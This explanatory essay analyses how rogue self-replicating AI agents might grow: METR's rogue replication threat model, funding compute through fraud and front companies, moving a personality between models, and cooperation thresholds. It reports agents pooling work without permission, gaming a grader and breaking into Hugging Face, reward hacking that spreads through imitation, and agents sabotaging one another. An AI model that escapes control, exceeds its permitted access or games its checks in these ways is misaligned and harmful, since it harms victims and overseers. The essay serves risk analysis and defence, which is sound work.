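The planted weaknesses in the Toronto network varied so much that a worm with a single method would have reached only a few of the 33 machines. Three machines had weaknesses that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training ended. The agents had access to published descriptions of these weaknesses and succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts. Mirai and Hajime also grew when they became able to infect new kinds of device, but a person had to write each update.

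The carrying capacity for an agent like this depends partly on the agent's own ability. Two-thirds of the failed attempts to take control in Toronto came from errors in the commands or code that the agent wrote after it had correctly identified the weakness. An agent whose model made fewer such errors would have more hosts in the same network, and an agent could switch to such a model when a company releases better open weights. However, a weight-copying agent can spread only to machines with enough memory to run its model, unless it finds a smaller model that is good enough.

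### Defenders with the same tools

Guan and colleagues suggest that organisations defend themselves by running similar agents on their own networks to find weaknesses before an attacker does, and by using AI to check that patches work. A network's owner has some advantages over an intruder because the owner already has access to every machine, can start before any outbreak, and can prevent most machines from contacting each other. Limiting contact would have made a large difference in the Toronto network, where the first machine could reach all the others.

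The agents' slowness also gives defenders time to respond. Slammer had infected most of its targets before anyone could react, while the Toronto agents took five days to reach half of a small, defenceless network. Guan and colleagues expect that time to shrink as models become faster.

Once a weakness is found, someone still has to fix it. Many owners were slow to patch against Code Red, and real attackers were using one of the three recent weaknesses in the Toronto tests within 10 hours of its publication. Automatic patching could remove much of the delay for a company with a security team, but it would do little for a cheap TV box whose manufacturer has stopped issuing updates and whose owner has no reason to suspect that anything unwanted is running on it.

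## AI agents that must pay for their computing

An agent that can earn money can rent a machine like any other customer, so it does not have to break into one. Income then becomes the limiting resource. A copy that cannot pay its rent stops running, even if nobody has noticed it or wants to shut it down.

*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) describes a scenario in which agents earn money through freelance work or cybercrime and spend it on computing until there are thousands or millions of copies. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) describes a similar idea, from Google DeepMind and other researchers, in which a larger fleet of agents brings in more revenue, which pays for a still larger fleet. This loop continues only if additional copies earn additional income, and a second copy that pitches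 to the same customers may add very little.

### METR's model of rogue replication

Joshua Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes worked the idea out in more detail for METR in November 2024, in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*. It goes roughly like this:

1. A capable model gets out of its developer's control, because the developer releases the weights, someone steals them, or the model copies them out itself.
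2. Agents running on the model earn money. The main example is business email compromise, in which criminals pose as a boss or supplier and persuade a company's staff to send a payment. With 5% of that market, the agents would make hundreds of millions of dollars a year.
3. The agents spend the money on computing. Front companies can often pass a seller's basic identity checks. Anyone can buy gaming graphics cards, which made up about a tenth of the computing available for running models, by METR's estimate.
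4. The agents spread their hardware over many hidden sites, so that the authorities cannot shut it all down at once.

Clymer, Wijk and Barnes found no decisive barrier to any of this. They disagreed about how large the population would grow, particularly whether it would exceed the equivalent of 10,000 H100 chips.

In 2026 an H100 rents for very roughly $2 to $4 an hour. At $3, 10,000 of them cost $30,000 an hour, or about $263 million a year. Whether the agents pass 10,000 H100s depends mostly on whether they can win and keep a share of fraud about as large as the one in METR's example. The 5% share is an assumption in the model, with no explanation of how the agents would get it. A shortage of chips would not stop them, since 10,000 is less than 0.1% of the data-centre GPUs that Guan and colleagues estimate Nvidia shipped in four years.

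In its later evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR treated rogue replication as one of two developments that could lead to an AI takeover, but thought rogue replication was very unlikely if models stayed on trend until April 2026. Under an aggressive projection, the best model would by then have an even chance of completing software tasks that take an expert about 13 hours. METR expected that evading police and fraud investigators would take much more reliability. It also noted that agents able to solve many hour-long coding problems still made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, and the forecast ran only to April 2026, so it does not cover models released since.

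METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. An agent that secretly ran on its developer's machines would not have to pay for computing. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, METR concluded that agents at all four companies could start minimal deployments of this kind but were bad at key parts of the process. In October, Sourbut (2026) still classed a full escape as hypothetical in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*.

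### Income, rent and growth

Qwen3.5-122B, the largest model that copied itself in Palisade's tests, ran on two H100s. At $3 each, the rent is $6 an hour, or $144 a day. Suppose that starting a new copy also costs $1,000 in deposits, new accounts and failed attempts. If a copy earns w dollars an hour, pays c in rent, lasts L hours and needs S dollars to start another copy, then over its lifetime it can pay for

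L(w − c)/S

new copies. This is its reproduction number. The table assumes that a copy lasts 30 days before someone shuts it down.

| Income per hour | Left after rent, per day | Time to pay for a new copy | New copies in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | −$24 | Never | 0 |
| $7 | $24 | 42 days | 0.7 |
| $12 | $144 | 7 days | 4.3 |

A copy that earns $7 an hour covers its rent, but a population of such copies still shrinks. If the rent rises by a dollar per chip, that copy loses money, and a copy earning $12 pays for 2.9 new ones instead of 4.3. Two H100s can serve several agents at once, so each agent could cost less, but small changes in the margin would still greatly affect growth.

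Income per copy also falls as copies multiply, because they compete for the same customers or victims. If all the work and fraud within the agents' reach brings in $30,000 an hour, rent alone limits the population to 5,000 copies, which would run on METR's figure of 10,000 chips. Start-up costs and shutdowns would keep the population below that limit. The limit would double if the rent halved or the agents switched to a model that needed half the hardware. A population that had stopped growing could still do serious harm. If the $30,000 an hour came entirely from fraud, the victims would lose at least $263 million a year.

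### Competing with firms and criminals

A common objection to METR's model is that the agent would have to compete for customers. A lawful company can run the same open-weight model, or a better one, without paying for hidden sites and front companies. If enough companies do this, they push the price of routine work down towards the cost of the hardware, and an agent with higher costs loses money. The advantage goes to whoever can survive on the lowest price, just as the strain that could survive on the fewest free devices displaced the other in the Mirai example.

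*AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) reports a small case outside the laboratory. Over six weeks in 2026, AI agents sent the news site Futurism more than a dozen emails asking for money. The agents came from a platform called iLands, and many offered to write articles for a fee, although Futurism could have generated such articles free with ChatGPT. One agent, "Yun", wrote that it had spent two weeks trying to earn its first $20, that its service listing had attracted no orders in 26 days, and that every action used up part of a fixed token budget. These details come from a begging email, so they may be invented, and there are no reports of the agents copying themselves. But if the account is true, Yun was failing to earn money because nobody needed what it sold.

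An AI agent that made money through fraud would have no lawful competitors, but it would compete with human criminals, who already commit fraud and can use AI models too. They would also compete with it for stolen computing. METR (2026) reported that in March 2026 thieves used a stolen key to consume a substantial amount of its credit for running AI models.

AI developers are another kind of rival. Their models keep improving, and companies and police can use those models to detect fraud. A population of rogue agents would have to improve at a similar pace with far less computing, or fall behind.

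Defenders of METR's model reply that an agent only has to cover its costs. It can spend everything it earns on hardware, whereas a human fraudster has to live on the proceeds, so it can survive on frauds that are not worth a person's time. This reply is good if the agent's rivals are people working by hand, but weaker if a rival is a criminal running a thousand agents on the same hardware. Even then, the rogue agents may have some advantage because the criminal still wants a profit and they may not be seeking one.

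Others point out that access to chips is loosely controlled. One participant in a forum debate about the threat had recently rented three servers with eight H100s each without any identity check. Governments could tighten the rules, but sellers in some countries might not follow them. People also disagree about what would happen if governments slowed AI development. Some argue that rogue agents would ignore the slowdown and could catch up with the companies. Others reply that a government able to enforce it could probably also restrict the agents' supply of chips.

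Competition from lawful firms supports the strong version of the claim better than anything in the malware cases does. The firms would hold down the agents' income without trying to defend anyone. But they would do so only in lawful markets, and an agent that cannot earn enough there to pay for its computing may turn to fraud. A commenter on *Personality Self-Replicators* is more hopeful, arguing that crime is a small part of the economy compared with trade, so people would be glad to do business with most self-copying agents. For that to happen, the agents would have to match the firms on cost or quality.

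### Cheap copies and expensive requests

A new copy costs much less for OpenClaw agents, which copy only small text files. *Personality Self-Replicators* estimates that even a megabyte of such files would upload in about a second, and several hosting companies offer small servers free. But every decision an agent makes requires a request to a model, which somebody has to pay for. Suppose the provider charges $4 per million tokens and an agent uses three million a day. One agent then costs $12 a day to run, and a hundred cost $1,200.

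One commenter on the post, who was running an OpenClaw agent for research, thought this expense made a serious outbreak unlikely for now. In the commenter's view, an effective agent needed one of the best and most expensive models, and crypto scams would not earn enough to pay for many of them. The commenter's own agent also rarely acted without asking permission. The commenter expected this to change once open-weight models matched the best models of March 2026, and guessed it would take six to nine months. The post's author, eggsyntax, put the chance of serious harm from such agents in 2026 below 20%.

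These agents' losses come mainly from their dependence on other companies. Only a few companies sell models good enough to run an agent for long, so those companies could stop most of the agents. They would first have to recognise them among the tens of trillions of tokens they together process each day. Card companies can easily block payments. Cryptocurrency payments are harder to stop because there may be nobody who can switch off a token, and the agents can move to a new one, though investigators can trace the transactions. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) argues that access to cryptocurrency should count as a dangerous capability, partly because it helps an agent acquire computing.

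A provider's decision can affect every copy at once. A population that adds 20% a day can withstand random losses of 5% a day, but it could disappear in an afternoon if every copy uses the same model and the provider learns to recognise and block them.

OpenAI has already suppressed something similar. In 2025 some users of GPT-4o came to believe that they had "awakened" a personality in the model, and these personalities encouraged users to post prompts that would bring them out in other people's conversations. OpenAI trained its models against the behaviour, sent suspicious conversations to a different model, and finally removed GPT-4o from its chat service despite protests. The prompts are still online, but they do not work well on other models. The suppression worked because OpenAI controlled the weights and no other developer hosted the personalities.

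### Moving a personality to another model

In April 2026, researchers published an experiment on whether such a personality could survive the loss of its model. They took one from Reddit and trained a version of GPT-4o to support it. This version then planned its own transfer to an unmodified GPT-4o, with help from Claude Sonnet 4.5. It specified which topics, vocabulary and behaviour to preserve, and the two models generated 50 matching conversations. The researchers used these to train the new copy.

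The researchers then asked each model to rate seven possible identities from −2 to +2, without giving it the text that described the personality. Unmodified GPT-4o rated the personality 1.08 points below the average of the other six, and the new copy rated it 1.38 points above. Training Llama-3.3-70B, a model from a different company, on the same conversations raised the difference only from 0.25 to 0.42.

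In a second test, the original read pairs of answers to 50 questions and tried to pick out its own. When both models had the descriptive text, it succeeded 58% of the time against the new copy and 52% against Llama, which is close to guessing. Without the text, it recognised the new copy as different 98% of the time. It also mistook unmodified GPT-4o, given only the text, for itself in 78% of cases. So the text, which an OpenClaw agent copies anyway, seems to determine most of the personality. However, the original is not a very reliable judge, since it so often mistook GPT-4o for itself.

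The experiment suggests that a personality can survive the loss of one provider if it can move to another. But the researchers supplied the training tools, the helper and the money, and they measured only resemblance. An agent that moves to a weaker model may keep its personality but become unable to earn enough to pay for its computing.

### One well-funded copy or a hundred poor ones

In the comments on *Personality Self-Replicators*, one reader expected the agents to be "r-selected", ecologists' term for species that produce many offspring and invest little in each. In the reader's example, a parent with one ether, a unit of cryptocurrency, could fund one child to use about 500 million tokens before it had to support itself, or a hundred children to use about 5 million each. The reader favoured the hundred because today's agents are bad at holding on to money, and if someone tricked one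 child out of its funds, 99 would be left.

Whether this is right depends on how the chance of success changes with the budget. If p(x) is the chance that a child becomes self-supporting on x tokens, then splitting a budget B among n children gives on average

n × p(B/n)

survivors. Suppose a child with 500 million tokens has a 60% chance and one with 5 million has a 2% chance. The hundred poor children then leave two survivors on average, and the single rich one leaves 0.6. If the poor child's chance is only 0.1%, the hundred leave 0.1, and the parent does better to fund one child well.

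Each child may also need a minimum starting budget. If finding a first paying customer takes 20 million tokens, all hundred children run out of money before they earn anything. Yun's 26 days without an order suggest that the minimum could be high. If the children are identical, a trick that empties one child's wallet may also empty most of the others.

The same reader predicted that once a niche could support a few such agents, they would quickly fill it and the niches next to it, because copying is cheap and agents would often deploy copies altered to suit slightly different work. This is plausible where income is easy to find. If it held, most agents would earn barely enough to cover their costs, so a modest rise in token prices or in losses could remove a large share of them.

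### Clumsy early agents as a barrier

The reader then suggested that incompetent early agents might be useful. They would run scams and crypto schemes badly, but well enough to take the easiest money, which they would waste on tokens. A more capable agent that arrived later would have less easy money left to fund rapid growth. This is the biotic resistance argument, with the incompetent agents as the resident species.

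Early agents can best shut out a newcomer by taking money that is not replenished, such as cryptocurrency in badly protected wallets. Wages and most fraud income renew each month, so the early agents would have to stay in business to keep a newcomer from taking them. They would probably fail, because a more capable agent can profit at prices too low for them to survive and can earn money in ways they cannot. Resident species made invading plants scarcer but rarely kept them out, and the early agents would be unusually weak competitors.

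The delay would be short in any case. Suppose the easy money would have let a capable agent start with 1,000 copies instead of one. Without it, the population would need about ten doublings to reach that size, which would take about 30 days if it doubled every three days.

Early agents might even help a later one. Their wallets would be easy to rob, and agents can also pay each other for services. If the early agents create demand for hosting that doesn't vet its customers, someone may build it, and the next agent can use it too. *Personality Self-Replicators* mentions Moltbunker, a project that advertised such a service, but calls it probably a scam.

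The more convincing benefit is that hosting companies, providers and banks would get practice recognising these agents while the agents were still easy to beat. That would prepare them for deliberate defence, so it does not support the strong version of the claim. People might also see the agents' foolish mistakes and conclude that there is nothing to worry about.

Defenders who remove only some of the agents may leave the hardier ones. The reader who hoped for clumsy agents called partial removal about the worst thing people could do, compared it with antibiotic resistance, and advised against any measure unlikely to remove every agent in a niche. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also predicts that copies that evade detection, earn more or resist interference will replace the rest. These agents can vary easily, since adding a line to a text file is enough to change one.

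Suppose 10 of 1,000 agents hide well, and each group adds 20% a day. Defenders remove 30% of the ordinary agents daily but only 5% of the hidden ones. The total falls to about 270 after 18 days, but this decline is misleading because the hidden agents are increasing. By day 33 the total is above 1,000 again, and nearly all the agents are hidden ones.

Selection for hiding makes an incomplete defence less effective over time, but usually not worse than no defence, so the advice to do nothing unless the measure is complete goes too far. If the defenders had left all the agents alone and money had not run short, there would have been about 237,000 agents by day 30, compared with about 700 with the defence. An incomplete defence can be worse than none when the agents share a limited income and hiding is expensive, because removing the ordinary agents frees money for hidden ones that might otherwise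 have lost the competition.

Replying to the comment, eggsyntax agreed about the danger but thought it less pressing while such agents were few and changed little from copy to copy. A provider that blocked them at that stage could remove them all, leaving no hidden minority to grow back.

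## Agents that work together, in one incident and in theory

An agent that cannot multiply alone might be able to with help from other agents. The growth conditions so far assume that each agent earns enough to rent machines, or takes them over, by itself, so each of a thousand agents has the same odds as a single agent. In July 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents pooled their work without permission, and about 700 of them attacked another company.

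### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. Each agent had to use one particular flaw in a program to retrieve secret data. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents without the filters that block hacking in its public products, and meant to keep them isolated from each other and from the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) attributes about 95% of the agents involved to a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and the rest to GPT-5.6 Sol.

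Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report, published the same day in August as METR's, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed with each other. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat, and discovered they could leave messages in a shared store of software. One agent started the main message board on the evening of 8 July, and 53 agents posted there within three hours. By the end of 13 July, agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

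Some agents became coordinators and assigned work to others. Agents running low on computing budget passed their notes to newcomers, and some ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but would give the others useful information. METR judges that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with much more time.

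The group also made large mistakes. Agents worked out early how to produce the secret data without using the flaw, but they expected a grader to read their records and disqualify them, a check OpenAI did not run. The agents then attacked Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and data, mainly to learn how the grading worked. Between 11 and 13 July they got into parts of its production systems and copied private data and code. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part.

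### How it ended

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped running at once. METR does not know why, but suspects that an outside process killed them. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack until 20 July, when it stopped the tests. By 23 July it had shut down the whole family of research models and locked away their weights, except for one version that it found and shut down on 29 July.

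The two reports describe agents recruiting other agents, not starting copies of themselves. The number of agents on the board rose as they discovered it and as OpenAI launched more on 10 and 11 July. Crawley and Tanaka count recruiting a running agent as growth, and by that definition the group grew, though its 1,200 members did not all run at the same time. But the group could recruit only agents that OpenAI had started, and they ran on OpenAI's machines.

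### A threshold created by teamwork

Crawley and Tanaka, writing in October 2026, cite the incident as a reason to study how groups of agents might grow. Unlike their model of independent agents, their second model has all the agents work together on one attempt at a time to get the computing they need for more agents:

τ dN/dt = N[κp(N) − μ]

- N is the number of agents.
- τ is the average length of an attempt.
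- p(N) is the probability that a joint attempt by N agents succeeds.
- κ is the average number of agents that a success adds for each existing agent.
- μ is the share of agents lost during one attempt.

The group grows if p(N) is greater than μ/κ, a threshold called p_crit. Suppose a success enlarges the group by half (κ = 0.5) and 10% of agents disappear during each attempt (μ = 0.1). The group then grows only if more than 20% of attempts succeed.

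To estimate how success depends on group size, Crawley and Tanaka treat an attempt as a search through branching choices. Each further step multiplies the number of paths to explore, but resolves only a fixed share of the cases that still fail. More agents can explore more paths, with diminishing returns:

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p_ref)(N/N_ref)^(−β)

Here p_ref is the success rate of a group of known size, N_ref, and β measures how much additional agents help. Setting p(N) equal to p_crit gives the critical size:

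N_crit = N_ref[(1 − p_ref)/(1 − p_crit)]^(1/β)

In their example, a laboratory tests groups of up to 16 agents and finds that 16 succeed 10% of the time, when growth requires 20%. They set β at 0.035, so doubling the group lowers the failure rate only from 90% to about 88%. The critical size is

16 × (0.90/0.80)^(1/0.035) ≈ 463

A group of 16 agents would shrink, while a group of 1,000 of the same agents would grow. The size above which a group grows is called an Allee threshold, and Argentine ants may have one too. Because of this threshold, a safety test on a small group can be falsely reassuring about a large one.

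Growth is slow just above the threshold. With the values of κ and μ above, a group of 1,000 succeeds 22% of the time and would need about 65 attempts to double at that rate. A group of 10,000 succeeds 28% of the time and would need about 17 attempts.

The critical size is very sensitive to the inputs, because the formula raises a ratio to the power 1/β, which is about 29 here:

| Change to the example | Critical size |
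|---|---|
| None | 463 |
| β is 0.07 | 86 |
| β is 0.0175 | 13,400 |
| 16 agents succeed 15% of the time, not 10% | 90 |
| Growth requires 25% success, not 20% | 2,900 |

So 463 is not a forecast, and Crawley and Tanaka do not present it as one. The last two rows matter more for safety because they show that a modestly better model could lower the threshold to a group of ordinary size, and that defenders who raised the loss rate by a quarter would multiply it by six.

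The model also assumes that a success makes room for new agents in proportion to the size of the group. That is reasonable if one agent finds a way in that all of them can use, as at Hugging Face, where agents posted credentials and techniques for the rest. But if each success added only one server, the gain per member would shrink as the group grew beyond a few agents. Growth would then get harder, and a large group would have no advantage.

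### When machines run short

Crawley and Tanaka hold κ constant, so their group never runs out of machines. The simplest way to add a shortage is to multiply κ by (1 − N/K), as in the logistic equation. This extension and its results are calculated here and do not come from their paper:

τ dN/dt = N[κ(1 − N/K)p(N) − μ]

With the example's numbers and room for 1,000 agents (K = 1,000), no group grows, because machines become scarce before the group is large enough to succeed often. With K at 100,000, groups of about 480 to 36,000 agents grow. Smaller groups die out, and larger ones shrink back towards 36,000. K has to be above roughly 10,000 for any group to grow.

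A lower ceiling hardly delays the early growth of independent agents that double every few days, but it can prevent any growth among agents that need each other's help. Scarcity could therefore stop a population while it was still small, which gives some support to the middle version of the claim, that growth stops at a harmless level. But this depends on K staying low, and agents can raise K by learning to use more kinds of machine. A group that never grows can also do harm, as the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face did.

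### Evidence on group size and success

Nobody has published a measurement of p(N) for the task of adding more agents. The nearest figures come from OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol in groups of 1, 4 and 16 on two other tasks. Crawley and Tanaka fitted their formula to these results and got β between 0.025 and 0.069 for exploiting known software flaws, and between 0.11 and 0.33 for difficult web searches. The range for software flaws alone would put the critical size in their example between about 90 and 1,800. Each fit also uses only three group sizes, and many other curves would pass through three points.

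By October 2026, public data on cyber tasks covered at most 16 agents, while OpenAI had already run about 10,000 at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids. Crawley and Tanaka also cite an experiment in which success at reproducing software rose with the logarithm of the number of agents, up to 1,024 agents. That fits their formula, but agents reproducing software do not face defenders.

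Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) compares agents that cooperate with agents that work separately. A team of 45 agents with a shared forum searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws and found 266, using 27 million tokens. Agents working separately found 21, using 6.5 million. The team found more flaws per token overall, but about half of its finds were in parts of the code that the separate agents had not been told to search. In the parts that both searched, they found about the same number of flaws per token. The team's main advantage was that it could choose where to look, though its members also built tools and specialised.

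Agents did worse on work in which they depended on each other. Anthropic asked teams of 10 to 80 agents to build a computer game. With two older models, the share of proposed changes that made it into the shared code fell steeply as the team grew. Agents running two newer models avoided this problem by rarely editing each other's files. Only agents running the newest model, Sonnet 5, both shared files and completed most of their changes. Newer agents may therefore lose less effort to coordination, which would raise β.

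In the Hugging Face attack, hundreds of agents worked together on a break-in, but it's unclear how much their number helped. One agent found working credentials on 10 July and the first way to extract internal data the next morning. A larger group is more likely to include an agent that makes such discoveries, but we don't know how well a group of 16 would have done.

### Would copies cooperate?

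Copies of one model have the same weights but can have different goals. Anthropic asked three instances of one model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about each other. They soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They shut down each other's processes and locked each other out, and some disguised their malicious code as another agent's. With two older models, most runs ended by force or never settled. With the newer Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent locked the others out and then undid the lockout.

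OpenAI's agents had a reason to cooperate, because many had impossible tasks and any general way of fooling the grader would help them all. But their behaviour went beyond self-interest. METR did not notice agents using the group's findings while leaving the work to others, and many wrote in their reasoning that they wanted to help their "peers". One agent agreed to a test that would probably ruin its chances, tried to delay it by two hours, and decided to go ahead after another agent pressed it to keep its word. Some of the agents that volunteered already expected to fail, so they had little to lose.

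OpenAI believes its models cooperated this way because it had trained them to work with other agents through an official tool, and the habit carried over to channels they improvised. A developer can therefore create or weaken cooperation between agents within one training run, far faster than natural selection could among Argentine ants.

Agents with the same weights can also take different sides. tbreak reports that Google DeepMind researchers gave 71 mathematical conjectures to 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro. After one agent found a way to fool the proof checker, fake solutions spread to all the remaining problems in 27 minutes. Other agents checked the fakes, refused to continue and filed complaints, although nobody had told them about the cheating. In the transcripts of the Hugging Face attack, METR found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that tried.

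### Cheating that spreads by example

A group can also grow because agents imitate each other, even when they gain nothing by it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents wrote code for problems that each had one faulty test, which correct code failed. They could report the fault or submit correct code anyway, but the instructions forbade writing code just to pass the faulty test.

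When agents running on one OpenAI model worked alone, 7% broke the rule. In teams that shared a record of each other's work, 94% of agents that had seen a teammate's cheat marked as accepted broke it, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. Cheating spread even when it was caught. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them also cheated.

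Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could read the latest code of six neighbours. One agent in each network was planted to cheat in every round. Three rounds after the first cheat, the share of cheats had risen to 30% where honest agents stayed silent, but was 12% where they posted warnings about the faulty test. When the networks moved on to a new problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. But in a separate experiment, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. The difference largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated in the experiments that included it.

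This is evidence of imitation, and these agents did not have to work together or give anything up for each other. But imitation could draw agents into a group whose members do. One agent in the Hugging Face attack recognised that the action was outside its task and then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The experiments suggest that this recruitment has limits, since warnings from honest agents reduced cheating and one model never followed the example.

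### The costs of size

Larger groups spend more effort on communication. By 9 July, listing the entries at the top level of OpenAI's message board produced 14 megabytes of text, and agents began to set up separate mailboxes. They also duplicated work, overwrote each other's files and mistook one agent for another. In an appendix, Crawley and Tanaka consider a group whose total useful work peaks at 1,500 agents and then falls because coordination takes so much effort. With the other numbers unchanged, only groups of between about 760 and 2,600 agents grow. A large group could avoid this upper limit by splitting into smaller teams, if its members recognised the problem.

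A large group is also easier to notice. Before the Hugging Face attack, a wave of agents sent so much traffic through the shared software store that it stopped working on 4 July, and the investigation revealed that agents had taken control of the store. A few agents would probably not have caused an outage. But people may notice suspicious activity and still not act on it. On 27 June, OpenAI's security staff had already linked such activity to the same test and advised that there was no need to stop it.

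The main model holds the loss rate constant, so it leaves out the danger that larger groups are easier to notice. In the example, 10,000 agents succeed 28% of the time and need 20% to maintain their numbers. If being more noticeable raised their loss rate by 41%, the group would stop growing.

### One fix for many copies

Identical agents tend to make the same choices, which makes them easier to predict and to stop. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for their copy of a project. In another, agents sharing a limited system all flooded it with requests. In one run, the system accepted 117 jobs out of 2.4 million requests. Anderson warns in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that misaligned behaviour may also be correlated across instances.

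If the agents need each other, a fix that works on identical copies does not have to reach all of them. In a group of 2,000 with a critical size of 463, a fix that disables 80% leaves 400, and in the model those 400 die out without further action. Independent agents could grow back from a single surviving copy, as they did in the Toronto experiment.

The survivors might still recover if they keep what the group has learned, because that knowledge could raise their success rate and so lower the critical size. New agents can also inherit this knowledge. On 6 July, OpenAI replaced the shared software store and erased its message board. Agents had built another board within three days. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the new store, and used them to regain control of it.
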